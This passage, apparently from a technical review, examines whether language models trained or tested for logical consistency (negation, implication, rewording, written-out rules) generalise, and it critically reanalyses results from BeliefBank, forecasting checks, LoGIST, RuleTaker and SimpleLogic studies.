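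The semantic loss does much better than ordinary fine-tuning in the first row, where ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to answer "no" to nearly everything. Calanzone and colleagues attribute this failure to the surplus of false facts and the lack of any information about the conclusions. With about the same number of facts drawn at random, conclusions included, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as the semantic loss had done with the conditions and the rules. So the rules seem to have substituted for the missing labels, which is useful to someone who has plenty of rules and few labelled conclusions. This isn't evidence that the model learned to reason from the rules, and a fairer comparison would have been with ordinary fine-tuning on the conclusions that the rules imply. The semantic loss has its clearest advantage at about 54 facts. At about 107, ordinary fine-tuning matched it in accuracy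 and nearly matched it in consistency.

Each of the 85 test subjects has some relative in the training set. The test subjects are 76 animals and nine plants, and the training subjects were an albatross, an adder, an ant, an ape, a cypress, a daffodil and a computer. The researchers compared the model's internal representations of the training and test subjects and suggest that high similarity between them explains the transfer, though they caution that such similarities may not reflect the features that matter.

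A model that generalises by resemblance should make mistakes where the resemblance is misleading. For example, one of the paper's illustrative rules is that birds can fly, and one of the test subjects is the penguin. Such exceptions are too rare to change the overall score much, so that score can't show whether the model handles them.

### Inherited properties and true statements

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, 2025) moved to larger models and harder tests. In one, they trained Llama 2 7B, Meta's open model from 2023, on properties of six broad classes (humans, dogs, cats, mammals, cars and boats) and tested it on 432 narrower kinds. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72, and consistency with the implications rose from 63% to 80%. But the only true facts in the test were those that each narrower kind shares with its class, so a model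 could do well by repeating what it had learned about dogs for every breed.

The other test used EntailmentBank, a set of science explanations laid out as trees. One tree combines "the ice melts" with "melting is a kind of phase change" to conclude that the ice undergoes a phase change, then adds another fact to conclude that its mass won't change. The model had been trained only on single implications from BeliefBank. Before this training, Llama's answers satisfied 87% of the implications in the shallowest trees and about 60% in the deeper ones. Afterwards, they satisfied 98% at every depth, and Calanzone and colleagues conclude that the training generalises to unseen constraints of the same type.

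The paper's appendix suggests that the trained model obeyed the implications because it answered "yes" to almost everything. EntailmentBank contains 2,635 statements, all of them true. Asked to answer "yes" or "no", the model answered "yes" to 2,557 of them, "no" to none, and gave neither answer to the other 78. A model that always answers "yes" can't break an implication. Another version was trained only on negation, and there was no reason to expect this training to improve implication. It also never answered "no", and it obeyed 99% of the implications when the answer words were "yes" and "no".

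Every statement in the science test was true, so "yes" was always the right answer. It is therefore impossible to tell from this test whether the implication-trained model recognised the science or defaulted to agreeing when the material was unfamiliar. The model could still answer "no", since it was highly accurate on BeliefBank, where most statements are false.

### Training on one rule and testing another

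BeliefBank also allowed a direct test of transfer between rules. Calanzone and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on implication, one on negation and one on both. The negation rule requires the model to accept exactly one of "an albatross is an organism" and "an albatross is not an organism". These are the results on the 85 new subjects:

| Training | F1 on the facts | Obeys implication | Obeys negation |
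|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 45% | 34% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the facts | 0.21 | 76% | 10% |
| Negation only | 0.22 | 14% | 48% |
| Implication only | 0.98 | 99% | 1% |
| Both | 0.75 | 76% | 82% |

Training on implication made the model almost perfect at implication but left it with almost no consistency under negation. The combination of 0.98 and 1% shows that the model judged plain statements correctly and gave the same answer when "not" was added. It must have been ignoring the "not", which nothing in its training had penalised.

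The negation row is harder to interpret because each figure is an average over four pairs of answer words. Training used two pairs, apparently "true"/"false" and "yes"/"no". With "true" and "false", negation training raised consistency under negation from 41% to 92% and left implication almost unchanged, at 28% compared with 30%. With "right" and "wrong", the negation-trained model scored 0% on both rules. So the fall in implication from 45% to 14% comes from unfamiliar answer words, and with familiar ones negation training neither helped nor harmed implication. Implication training, by contrast, harmed negation with all four pairs.

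The researchers describe most of the transfer between rules as positive, based partly on a third rule, reverse implication (if an albatross is not a living thing, then it is not an organism). Scores on this rule rose from 47% to 72% after negation training. However, when the first statement is known to hold, the published formula counts the answer "true" to the second as a breach, although the rule requires that answer. Unless this is a misprint, the scores don't measure whether the model follows the rule. The researchers also report that negation training made the model more factual, but F1 falls from 0.27 to 0.22 in their table of results.

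Training on both rules worked with all four pairs of answer words. The resulting model did somewhat worse on implication than the specialist, and somewhat worse at predicting text in general. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 52 to 62, compared with 117 after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, reached nearly the same results after training on both rules. Size alone did not replace training, since Llama 2 70B, which is ten times larger, followed the negation rule only 13% of the time without it.

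Calanzone and colleagues sensibly advise practitioners to train on the rules that matter for the intended use, and on all of them together when in doubt. In doing so, they concede that practitioners shouldn't expect a model to follow a rule more consistently without training on it. This fits the earlier BERT experiment, where training on symmetry helped only modestly with transitivity.

### Combining "not", "and" and "or"

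Transfer looks more likely when the new rule is built from familiar parts. In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) trained models on simple facts and on claims containing a single "not", "and" or "or". A model is consistent on "p and q" if it accepts the claim exactly when it accepts both parts separately. The test included mixed forms absent from training, such as "p and (q or r)".

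This is compositional generalisation, and the results were mixed. Consistency on some of the untrained forms fell after training. If the models had learned what "and" and "or" mean, they shouldn't have become less consistent on statements that nest one inside the other.

The tests also covered a narrow kind of negation. Ghosh and colleagues mostly negated a true claim by replacing a name in it with a wrong one. A model can handle the result by recognising that it is false, without processing a negation, so success on these tests doesn't show how the model would treat "an albatross is not an organism". The logical laws in the tests weren't all new to the models either, because the training data partly covered De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (p and q)" into "not p, or not q".

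### Forecasts that should add up

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked directly whether training on some rules and facts carries over to others. The question matters because training and testing for consistency can cover only a finite list of rules. If improving a model's consistency on some rules also improved it on the rest, the list could serve as a measure of whether the model has a coherent picture of the world.

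They used questions about the future, for which nobody has an answer key yet. Will more than half of the US Senate be women in 2035? The probability of "yes" and the probability of the opposite event should add up to 1. Paraphrases of a question should get the same probability. And for two events A and B, Bayes' rule requires two ways of calculating the chance that both happen to agree:

$$P(B)\,P(A \mid B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

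They used a prompt as an easy substitute for retraining the models. It told the model to write down the opposite question first and then answer both together, so the model reasons about the same pair whichever question it receives. A second prompt, aimed at paraphrases, told the model to rewrite the question in a standard form first. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

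| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, paraphrase prompt | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase prompt | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

The negation prompt reduced GPT-4's strong violations of the negation check from 19 of 175 pairs to 5. Consistency across paraphrases got slightly worse in both models, while consistency with Bayes' rule improved in one and worsened in the other. Fluri and colleagues call this "a small bit of evidence" that improving one check doesn't necessarily improve consistency in general.

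The changes are indeed small. GPT-4's paraphrase violations rose from 13 of 104 questions to 18, and there were only 51 sets of questions for Bayes' rule. The paraphrase prompt failed to improve consistency across paraphrases, yet it cut GPT-3.5's violations of Bayes' rule from 35 to 23, though nothing in the prompt suggests it would. Changes of this size may have little to do with the prompt's instructions. The Bayes column also isn't comparable with the others, because its score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of just 0.04 counts as a strong violation.

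The prompt also had no obvious way to help with the other checks, because it makes two particular questions share one line of reasoning. Training changes the model itself, and its effects might spread further, so this result is weaker evidence about training than the BeliefBank experiment is.

A better model helped on more checks than a better prompt did. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 reduced violations on all three checks and on a fourth, which requires forecasts of quantities such as sporting records to move in only one direction over the years. The improvement was smallest for Bayes' rule. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human, sometimes evaluates positions differently even though they are equivalent by the rules of chess. Letting it search eight times as many positions similarly reduced these failures, by a factor of 3 to 6.6 depending on the check.

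Those violation rates are out of date, since both GPT models are from 2023 or earlier, but the 2026 results for GPT-5.4-mini show that newer models can still be inconsistent. A newer model's higher score on many checks doesn't establish that training on one rule carries over to others, because its developers changed much more than its training on any one rule.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) develops the forecasting checks further and measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. If a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out at most $1. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, so the checks are useful for ranking forecasters before outcomes are known. But making one forecaster more consistent wouldn't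 necessarily make it more accurate, since a stronger model may simply be better at both.

### Repairing the answers afterwards

One way to avoid relying on transfer is to correct the model's answers without changing the model. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of inconsistent answers from Macaw, which answers "yes" to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?", but "no" to "Does a magpie have wings?"

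BeliefBank is a system as well as a dataset. Kassner and colleagues, who built it in 2021, stored a model's answers in a memory and passed them to a weighted MaxSAT solver, a program that looks for the set of truth values with the lowest total penalty. Changing an answer adds a penalty, and so does breaking a rule. As an invented example, suppose the penalties for changing the three magpie answers are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, in the order above, and the penalty for breaking the rule is larger than any of them. The solver would change the last answer to "yes", because that adds the smallest penalty.

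The solver doesn't have to generalise, because it applies the rule directly to whatever answers it receives. It works the same way whether the subject is a magpie or a computer, and whether or not any training data resembled the question. If someone supplies the right rules and sets high enough penalties for breaking them, the repaired answers obey the rules whenever possible.

The solver's answers may not be correct. If the model has high confidence in a wrong answer and low confidence in a right one, the solver will change the right one.

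The main difficulty is supplying the rules, because people leave out what seems obvious. Cheng and colleagues describe a problem whose premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. A solver can't conclude that Harry gained knowledge unless someone also specifies that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. ConCoRD, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, avoids handwritten rules by using an NLI model to work out which answers entail or contradict each other, and then runs the solver. But NLI models are themselves inconsistent about entailment and contradiction, so the original problem returns.

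On BeliefBank's test facts, Macaw trained with the semantic loss on the 796 conditions reached an F1 of 0.96 and satisfied 99% of the implications, compared with 0.91 and 91% for ConCoRD. Calanzone and colleagues take this as evidence that training works better, but the comparison was uneven because their model was trained with BeliefBank's own rules, while ConCoRD had to infer how the statements were related.

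Repair also takes time on every use. Answering all the training and test questions took 3,669 seconds with ConCoRD and 2,405 with the trained model. Training took a further 2,124 seconds, so the trained model's total time, including training, would fall below ConCoRD's during the second run. The solver's search can grow exponentially on harder problems, and Cheng and colleagues warn that some logical problems would take current solvers weeks or months.

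Calanzone and colleagues point out that a solver guarantees consistency only among the answers it processes together. If two separate batches include questions about the magpie's wings, the solver may reach a different conclusion in each. A developer could combine the two methods, using training to make most answers consistent and a solver to catch violations of the most important rules.

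## Does consistency survive when the same logic is reworded?

"If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" express the same rule. A model that has learned the rule, rather than one wording of it, should draw the same conclusions from both. Many models released in 2025 and 2026 still don't do this reliably, and training them to reason accurately in one wording doesn't make them consistent across others.

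### One question in five versions

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* tests how commercial models handle rewording without extra training for it. Its questions come in families, each with a base question and four rewrites. In the slightly shortened example below, every version also states that it is raining.

| Version | Rule | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
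| Base | If it's raining, the ground is wet. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground isn't wet, it isn't raining. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | as in the base | Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet? | Yes |
| Negation flip | as in the base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
| Passive voice | as in the base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

The passive version is a control, since it changes the phrasing but leaves "if" and "not" alone. A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five questions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 60.3% of families, compared with about 95% expected if it had answered the rewrites as accurately as the base questions and its mistakes had been independent.

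The last three columns of the next table give the share of families in which the model correctly answered both the base question and that column's rewrite.

| Model | Base questions | Whole families | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
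| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

The logic clearly caused errors for GPT-5.4-mini, because it scored 26 points lower on contrapositives than on the passive control. That isn't clear for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did about as badly on the control as on the contrapositives.

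### What extra reasoning changes

Turning on built-in reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%. Prompting it to think step by step with built-in reasoning off added only 1.4 points.

Reasoning had two large effects on GPT-5.4 that cancelled out. On families with nested negations, consistency rose from 50% to 94%. On families about "all" and "some", it fell from 92% to 20% because the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions. All 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key, but some may be defensible. In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" doesn't imply that there is a unicorn, so a cautious reasoner could decline to infer "some" from "all".

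Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 more on a simpler task. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave it shuffled statements about the order of people in a line, such as "James is in front of Andrew", then asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. The reworded version replaced some statements with their converse, such as "Andrew is behind James". For lines of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 79.2% of the time without reasoning and 99.4% with high reasoning effort. For 2,048 people, the high-effort figure fell to 67.0%, but the researchers also changed how they chose which statements to reword, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

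### When "not" has two readings

A rewording test depends on both sentences meaning the same thing, which is hard to guarantee in English. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether, for example, someone who "must" be at a party will "probably" be there. They switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. Average accuracy stayed within a four-point range across five affirmative wordings, such as "Is it true that...?" and "Does it follow that...?"

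Two of Anthropic's models were much less accurate when the question used the negated wordings "not correct" or "not valid" instead of "incorrect" or "invalid". Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 78.1% to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

As Hasan and colleagues point out, "Is it not correct that...?" is ambiguous, because English speakers often use it to invite a "yes". Guessing would give about 50%, so scores near 20% suggest that the models usually read the question this way. If the answer key had used that reading, Sonnet 4.6 would have scored about 82% and Opus 4.7 about 79%, close to their scores with "incorrect" and "invalid". The models may have applied the logic equally well with all three wordings but interpreted this question differently from the answer key.

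### Larger models and probabilistic consistency

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, found that larger models can be less consistent than smaller ones. They studied base models, which have learned to predict the next word but have not been trained as assistants. They measured the probability each model gave to certain words after a phrase such as "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of", rather than asking it questions. That species is the cat flea, so if "flea" is a valid next word, "insect" should be too.

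Next-word probabilities can't measure validity directly, because all the possible words compete for a total of 1. Richardson and colleagues therefore multiply each word's odds by roughly the number of plausible alternatives. From the two adjusted probabilities, they calculate the probability that the rule holds, with the same formula as in the semantic loss:

$$P(\text{rule}) = 1 - p_{\text{flea}}\,(1 - p_{\text{insect}})$$

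If both probabilities were 0.5, this would be 0.75, which they use as the chance level. Their score measures how far a model gets from chance towards certainty:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{rule}) - 0.75}{1 - 0.75}$$

These are the results for two of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 12 billion parameters:

| Model | "flea" | "insect" | P(rule) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
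| Gemma 3 270M | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.19 | −2.2 |

Across all such examples, the 270M model beat chance in 79.7% of cases and the 12B model in 45.2%. For transitivity, the figures were 81.0% and 40.4%. Llama and Qwen models showed the same trend.

But the larger model's prediction is better, because "flea" is more informative than "insect". The smaller model satisfies the rule almost vacuously, because it gives "flea" a probability of only 0.07. The larger model's low probability for "insect" probably reflects writers' preference for the more specific word, rather than a failure to classify fleas as insects. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

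They also repeated the test, this time requiring the true statements themselves to hold, so that models couldn't satisfy a rule vacuously. On the implication rule, the smallest and largest Gemma models then scored almost the same, at 39.5% and 40.7%. The smallest and largest Qwen models also scored almost the same as each other. Only the Llama models still got worse with size, falling from 60.8% to 43.9%.

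Model size made little difference to consistency on negation. A word should be plausible after either "A golden retriever is a" or "A golden retriever is not a", but not after both. Each of the 12 models beat chance on this rule in only 16% to 23% of cases.

### Training on "if" and testing on "or"

In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on logic problems makes a model's answers more stable. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,500 problems whose rules all had the form "if... then". They then tested it on 900 new problems, each in its original wording and several equivalent wordings. The model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or uncertain. The table applies their rewrites to an invented rule.

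| Rewrite | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | | If Ana runs or swims, she is tired. |
| Material implication | "If P, then Q" becomes "not P, or Q" | It is not the case that Ana runs or swims, or she is tired. |
| Double negation | "P" becomes "not not P" | If it is not the case that Ana fails to either run or swim, she is tired. |
| De Morgan | "P or Q" becomes "not both not P and not Q" | If Ana does not both fail to run and fail to swim, she is tired. |

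A fourth test set mixed the rewrites at random within each problem. The model's answer differed from its answer to the original problem in 19.0% of cases after supervised training on worked solutions, 30.6% after training with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and 37.1% after GRPO. All three versions of the model had similar accuracy on the original problems, between 68% and 71%.

None of this training aimed at consistency. The supervised version learned to imitate correct reasoning, and the other two earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Training for accuracy didn't produce consistency here, but we can't tell from these results how well training for consistency would have worked. Liu and colleagues also give no figure for Llama before training, so it's unclear whether training made it more or less consistent.

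Some answers may also have changed by chance rather than because of the rewording. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Liu and colleagues measured this noise for three untrained models, including OpenAI's o3, but not for the trained models. Rewording changed 21% to 37.5% of the untrained models' answers, about 20 percentage points more than repeating the same question did.

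The noise could be substantial. When Jiang and Zhai asked Qwen3.5-9B, a model of similar size to Llama 3.1 8B, each question about lines of people twice, its two answers differed about 30% of the time. Their task and settings were different, so this figure can't simply be subtracted from the 37%. But the GRPO version of Llama changed 37% of its answers on the mixed rewrites and lost only 7.5 points of accuracy, so many of the changes must have been from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another, as one would expect from noise.

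The rewrites may also be harder to understand. Liu and colleagues argue against this explanation by comparing two rewritten test sets. From one set to the other, o3's answers changed from right to wrong in 12.5% of cases and from wrong to right in 10.8%. However, two equally difficult sets would also produce similar percentages. The material implication sentence is also ambiguous, since "It is not the case that" could apply to everything that follows it, including Ana being tired.

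Explaining the equivalences in the prompt hardly helped. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy on mixed rewrites from 67.7% to 70.4% but lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

### Giving the model a diagram of the logic

Liu and colleagues' remedy, LoGIST, gives the model a second input that stays the same when the wording changes. This input comes from a decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that determines whether a formula is true. To build one for "If Ana runs or swims, she is tired", put the basic statements in a fixed order: runs, swims, tired. Then work through them:

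1. Suppose Ana runs. The rule reduces to "Ana is tired".
2. Suppose she doesn't run. The rule reduces to "If Ana swims, she is tired". If she swims, this again leaves "Ana is tired". If she doesn't, the rule is true whatever else happens.
3. Merge the two copies of "Ana is tired" into one question, and remove any question whose answer makes no difference.

The result is:

```
Does Ana run?     yes: go to "Is Ana tired?"    no: go to "Does Ana swim?"
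Does Ana swim?    yes: go to "Is Ana tired?"    no: TRUE
Is Ana tired?     yes: TRUE                     no: FALSE
```

The De Morgan version gives the same diagram. If Ana runs, she doesn't fail to do both, so the rule again reduces to "Ana is tired". Any two equivalent formulas about the same statements have identical diagrams if the statements are in the same order.

LoGIST joins all the facts and rules in a problem with "and" and builds a single diagram from them. A small separate network converts the diagram into an embedding, a list of numbers. Liu and colleagues first trained this network to give similar embeddings to diagrams of the same shape and different embeddings to diagrams of different shapes. They then added connections that let Llama use the embedding while processing the text, and trained Llama and these connections together.

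The table shows how often the answer changed without and with LoGIST.

| Training | Material implication | Double negation | De Morgan | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 25.7% → 20.1% | 18.4% → 14.2% | 17.9% → 13.1% | 19.0% → 15.8% |
| PPO | 31.5% → 15.3% | 29.7% → 15.9% | 32.0% → 15.9% | 30.6% → 13.9% |
| GRPO | 38.1% → 19.9% | 32.5% → 20.1% | 34.7% → 22.4% | 37.1% → 16.6% |

The share of answers that changed on mixed rewrites fell to between 14% and 17%. Accuracy improved less. With GRPO, it rose from 62.7% to 66.8% on these rewrites, so many of the newly stable answers were still wrong.

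Liu and colleagues also tried putting the diagram into the prompt as text, one line per question. With supervised training, this raised the share of changed answers on mixed rewrites from 19.0% to 21.3%. They attribute this to the model not learning to use the description, especially when its only feedback was whether the final answer was correct. A result from GRPO on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, supports this explanation. Accuracy on mixed rewrites was 59.0% without LoGIST, 59.5% with LoGIST but without the embedding network's own training, and 62.0% with that training. The diagram therefore seems to help only when some part of the system has already learned to interpret it.

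LoGIST needs the problem in formal logic at test time as well as during training. Liu and colleagues supplied the correct formulas in the main experiments, but they also tested formulas that an untrained copy of Llama translated from the text of each problem. On the mixed rewrites, 73.6% of Llama's translations had the correct structure. The GRPO version with LoGIST was 65.6% accurate with Llama's translations, compared with 66.8% with the correct formulas. The paper doesn't report how often answers changed when the model used the translations.

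This requirement limits what the improvement shows about Llama. A conventional program has already worked out that the two wordings are equivalent, so part of the model's input is identical in both cases. With correct formulas, the program could also answer the question itself. It would add the negation of the statement to the facts and rules, then check whether any assignment of true and false values makes them all true. If none does, the statement follows.

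### Training directly on pairs of wordings

Jiang and Zhai did train Qwen3.5-9B for consistency, using their questions about order. The supervised training covered six relations, including left and right, seniority and order of arrival, and the test used "in front of" and "behind". They trained one version of the model on matched pairs of wordings. For another, they added a consistency loss, which penalised differences between the model's answer probabilities for the two wordings.

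Both trained versions reached 100% on the relations they had trained on. On "in front of" and "behind", the untrained model gave the same answer to both wordings 57.3% of the time. Training on pairs raised this to 58.0%, and adding the consistency loss raised it to 58.3%. Random yes-or-no answers would agree half the time, so the training barely transferred, even though ordering people from front to back follows the same logic as ordering them from left to right.

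GRPO transferred much better. After training on 19 relations, the model's agreement across wordings on 12 others rose from 60.0% to 83.5% in one run and to 81.3% in a second. Jiang and Zhai caution that the two methods also differed in training data and amount of training, so this isn't a fair comparison.

Each answer earned one point if it was correct, plus a bonus of up to a quarter of a point for agreeing with the model's answers to other wordings of the question more often than expected by chance. The bonus had no effect because of how GRPO rescales rewards. It takes the rewards for several answers to one prompt, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. If three of four answers are correct, rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 become 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. If the bonus raises the three correct answers to 1.25, the rescaled numbers are the same. Because the only answers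 were "yes" and "no", the bonus could change the gap between the two rewards but not which answer scored higher, and the rescaling removed any change in the gap.

Jiang and Zhai then changed the method so that the bonus could influence training. The revised method improved agreement by 1.8 points in one run and 0.2 in another, no more than the usual variation between runs. The most common answer across wordings was nearly always the correct one, so rewarding agreement pushed the model in almost the same direction as rewarding correctness.

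The improvement from GRPO also depended on the length of the line. Training used lines of 16 to 128 people. With lines of 256 people or more, the model's answers to the "in front of" and "behind" wordings agreed less often than chance would predict.

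## Do models trained on problems with written-out rules learn to apply them?

When the rules are part of the model's input and change from one problem to the next, the model has to learn a procedure for applying whatever rules it receives. That procedure should also work on rules absent from training. In 2020, models trained this way scored almost perfectly. Other researchers then generated the problems differently, and similar models often scored close to chance.

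### Facts, rules and a query

The problems that Clark and colleagues used look like this:

```
Fact:   Nails are made of iron.
Rule:   Anything made of iron is a metal.
Rule:   Metals conduct electricity.
Rule:   Insulators do not conduct electricity.
Query:  Nails conduct electricity. True or false?
```

The answer is "true", but it becomes "false" if the first rule instead makes iron an insulator. Clark and colleagues report that their model, RuleTaker, changes its answer to match, so it isn't relying only on what it had already learned about nails.

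A program generated the training problems, each with up to 16 facts and nine rules, and worked out the answers. Any statement it couldn't prove counted as false. The depth of a problem is the number of steps in its proof, so the problem about nails has a depth of 2.

After training on depths up to 5, RoBERTa answered 99% of new problems correctly. A version trained on depths up to 3 still got 97.6% right at depth 5, which suggests it learned a general procedure. But a version trained on depths up to 2 got only 37.2% right at depth 5, which is worse than guessing. In its training problems, statements without a short proof were false, so it may have learned to reject anything that needs a longer one.

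RuleTaker scored above 90% on five of six variants of problems that other people had written by hand. It scored 66% on crowd workers' paraphrases of artificial problems, and 98% after training on such paraphrases. Clark and colleagues leave open whether this is reasoning.

### Attacks that change the correct answer

A common way to test a text classifier is to replace a few words with synonyms and see whether its answer changes. This assumes that the correct answer stays the same, but small edits to logic problems often change it. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example: Mark is smart, if Mark is smart then John is tall, and tall people are nice. Together these statements prove that John is nice. If an attack changes the first to "Mark is intelligent", the proof fails, because no rule mentions being intelligent.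 A model that now answers "false" is right, but the usual scoring counts the changed answer as a successful attack.

Most of the apparent successes of two standard attacks, HotFlip and TextFooler, came from edits that changed the correct answer. By the usual scoring, which keeps the original answer, the attacks succeeded against RoBERTa on 81% and 84% of RuleTaker problems. When Gaskell and colleagues recomputed the correct answer after each edit using ProbLog, a logic programming system, the success rates fell to 22% and 10%.

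Their own attacker, LAVA, is a neural network that chooses among three kinds of edit:

- negate the query;
- delete a fact or a rule;
- replace a fact with a rule that has the fact as its conclusion and other facts as its conditions.

LAVA can replace "Dave is big" with "If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big". This adds a step to the proof but doesn't change the answer, as long as both conditions still follow from the rest of the problem. ProbLog solves each edited problem, and LAVA learns to choose edits that make the target model's answer differ from ProbLog's.

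RoBERTa was 99.3% accurate on ordinary problems, but LAVA made it fail on 28.6% of them, while random edits made it fail on 10.4%. When LAVA produced 16 versions of each problem and kept the most effective, it succeeded nearly half the time. The attack worked more often on problems with longer proofs, succeeding on 19.3% of those whose proof used one sentence and 47.4% of those whose proof used three or more.

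Gaskell and colleagues read through the successful attacks and found several weaknesses:

- RoBERTa often gave the wrong answer when the query appeared among the conditions of a rule. "If Fiona is round and Dave is big, then..." doesn't establish that Dave is big, but the model tended to treat it as if it did.
- When LAVA deleted a fact at the far end of a long proof, the model often still accepted the conclusion. It may have traced the proof back only part of the way.
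- It made mistakes with quantified rules, which apply to anyone who meets the condition. It confused "if someone is happy then they like John" with "if someone is happy then Anne likes John".

LAVA's edits can't create quantified rules, so the attack didn't target that last weakness and may understate it. Gaskell and colleagues think shortcuts play only a minor role, because otherwise the model would have failed more often.

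They then continued training RoBERTa on both the original problems and LAVA's edited versions. Its accuracy rose from 71.4% to 96.9% on the edited problems and from 99.3% to 99.7% on the original ones. But they measured the first gain on the same edited problems they had added to the training data. They don't report training a new attacker against the retrained model, so their results don't show whether it had become harder to attack.

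### An algorithm that BERT could run

RuleTaker's errors might come from the English, from the negations, or from a network too small for the task. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces SimpleLogic, a set of problems designed to exclude all three explanations. Every problem is about one person, Alice, and uses between 5 and 30 adjectives. The facts have the form "Alice is happy". The rules have one to three conditions and no negation, as in "If happy and tired, then calm". Each problem has at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and its depth is at most 6.

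A simple algorithm called forward chaining solves every such problem:

1. List the adjectives that the facts give.
2. Find every rule whose conditions are all on the list, and add its conclusion to the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list stops growing. The query is true if its adjective is on the list.

Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can run this algorithm by setting BERT's parameters by hand. BERT processes text in 12 successive layers. With these parameters, the first layer converts each rule into a record of its conditions and conclusion, each with a number that indicates whether it has been proved so far. Every later layer carries out one round of step 2, in two stages.

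In the first stage, BERT's attention mechanism, which moves information between different parts of the text, finds where each condition appears as the conclusion of a rule or fact and copies the number from there. The copied number is slightly inexact, between 0.8 and 1 if the adjective is proved and between 0 and 0.2 if it isn't.

In the second stage, the layer adds up the three numbers for each rule. (Rules with fewer than three conditions get extra ones that are always true.) If the sum is $s$, the layer then calculates

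$$10\,\big[\max(0,\; s-2.3) - \max(0,\; s-2.4)\big]$$

If all three conditions are proved, $s$ is at least 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and the result is exactly 1. If one of them isn't proved, $s$ is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2, and the result is 0. The rule's conclusion therefore counts as proved only when all its conditions are proved.

With these parameters, BERT solved every SimpleLogic problem up to a depth of 10. The network can therefore represent the solution, so a failure after ordinary training must have another cause.

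### Two samples of the same problems

How should one choose the training problems? Drawing evenly from all possible problems doesn't work, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods:

- **Rules first:** choose how many adjectives, facts and rules there will be, generate them at random, and then work out the answer.
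- **Answers first:** decide at random which adjectives will be true of Alice, and then generate facts and rules that agree with this.

Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, but some problems are more likely under one method than the other. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method, spread evenly over the seven depths, and trained BERT on them. The last two rows of the table show a version of BERT trained on both samples. Zhang and colleagues also tested this version on an altered answers-first sample with more alternative proofs per problem.

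| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
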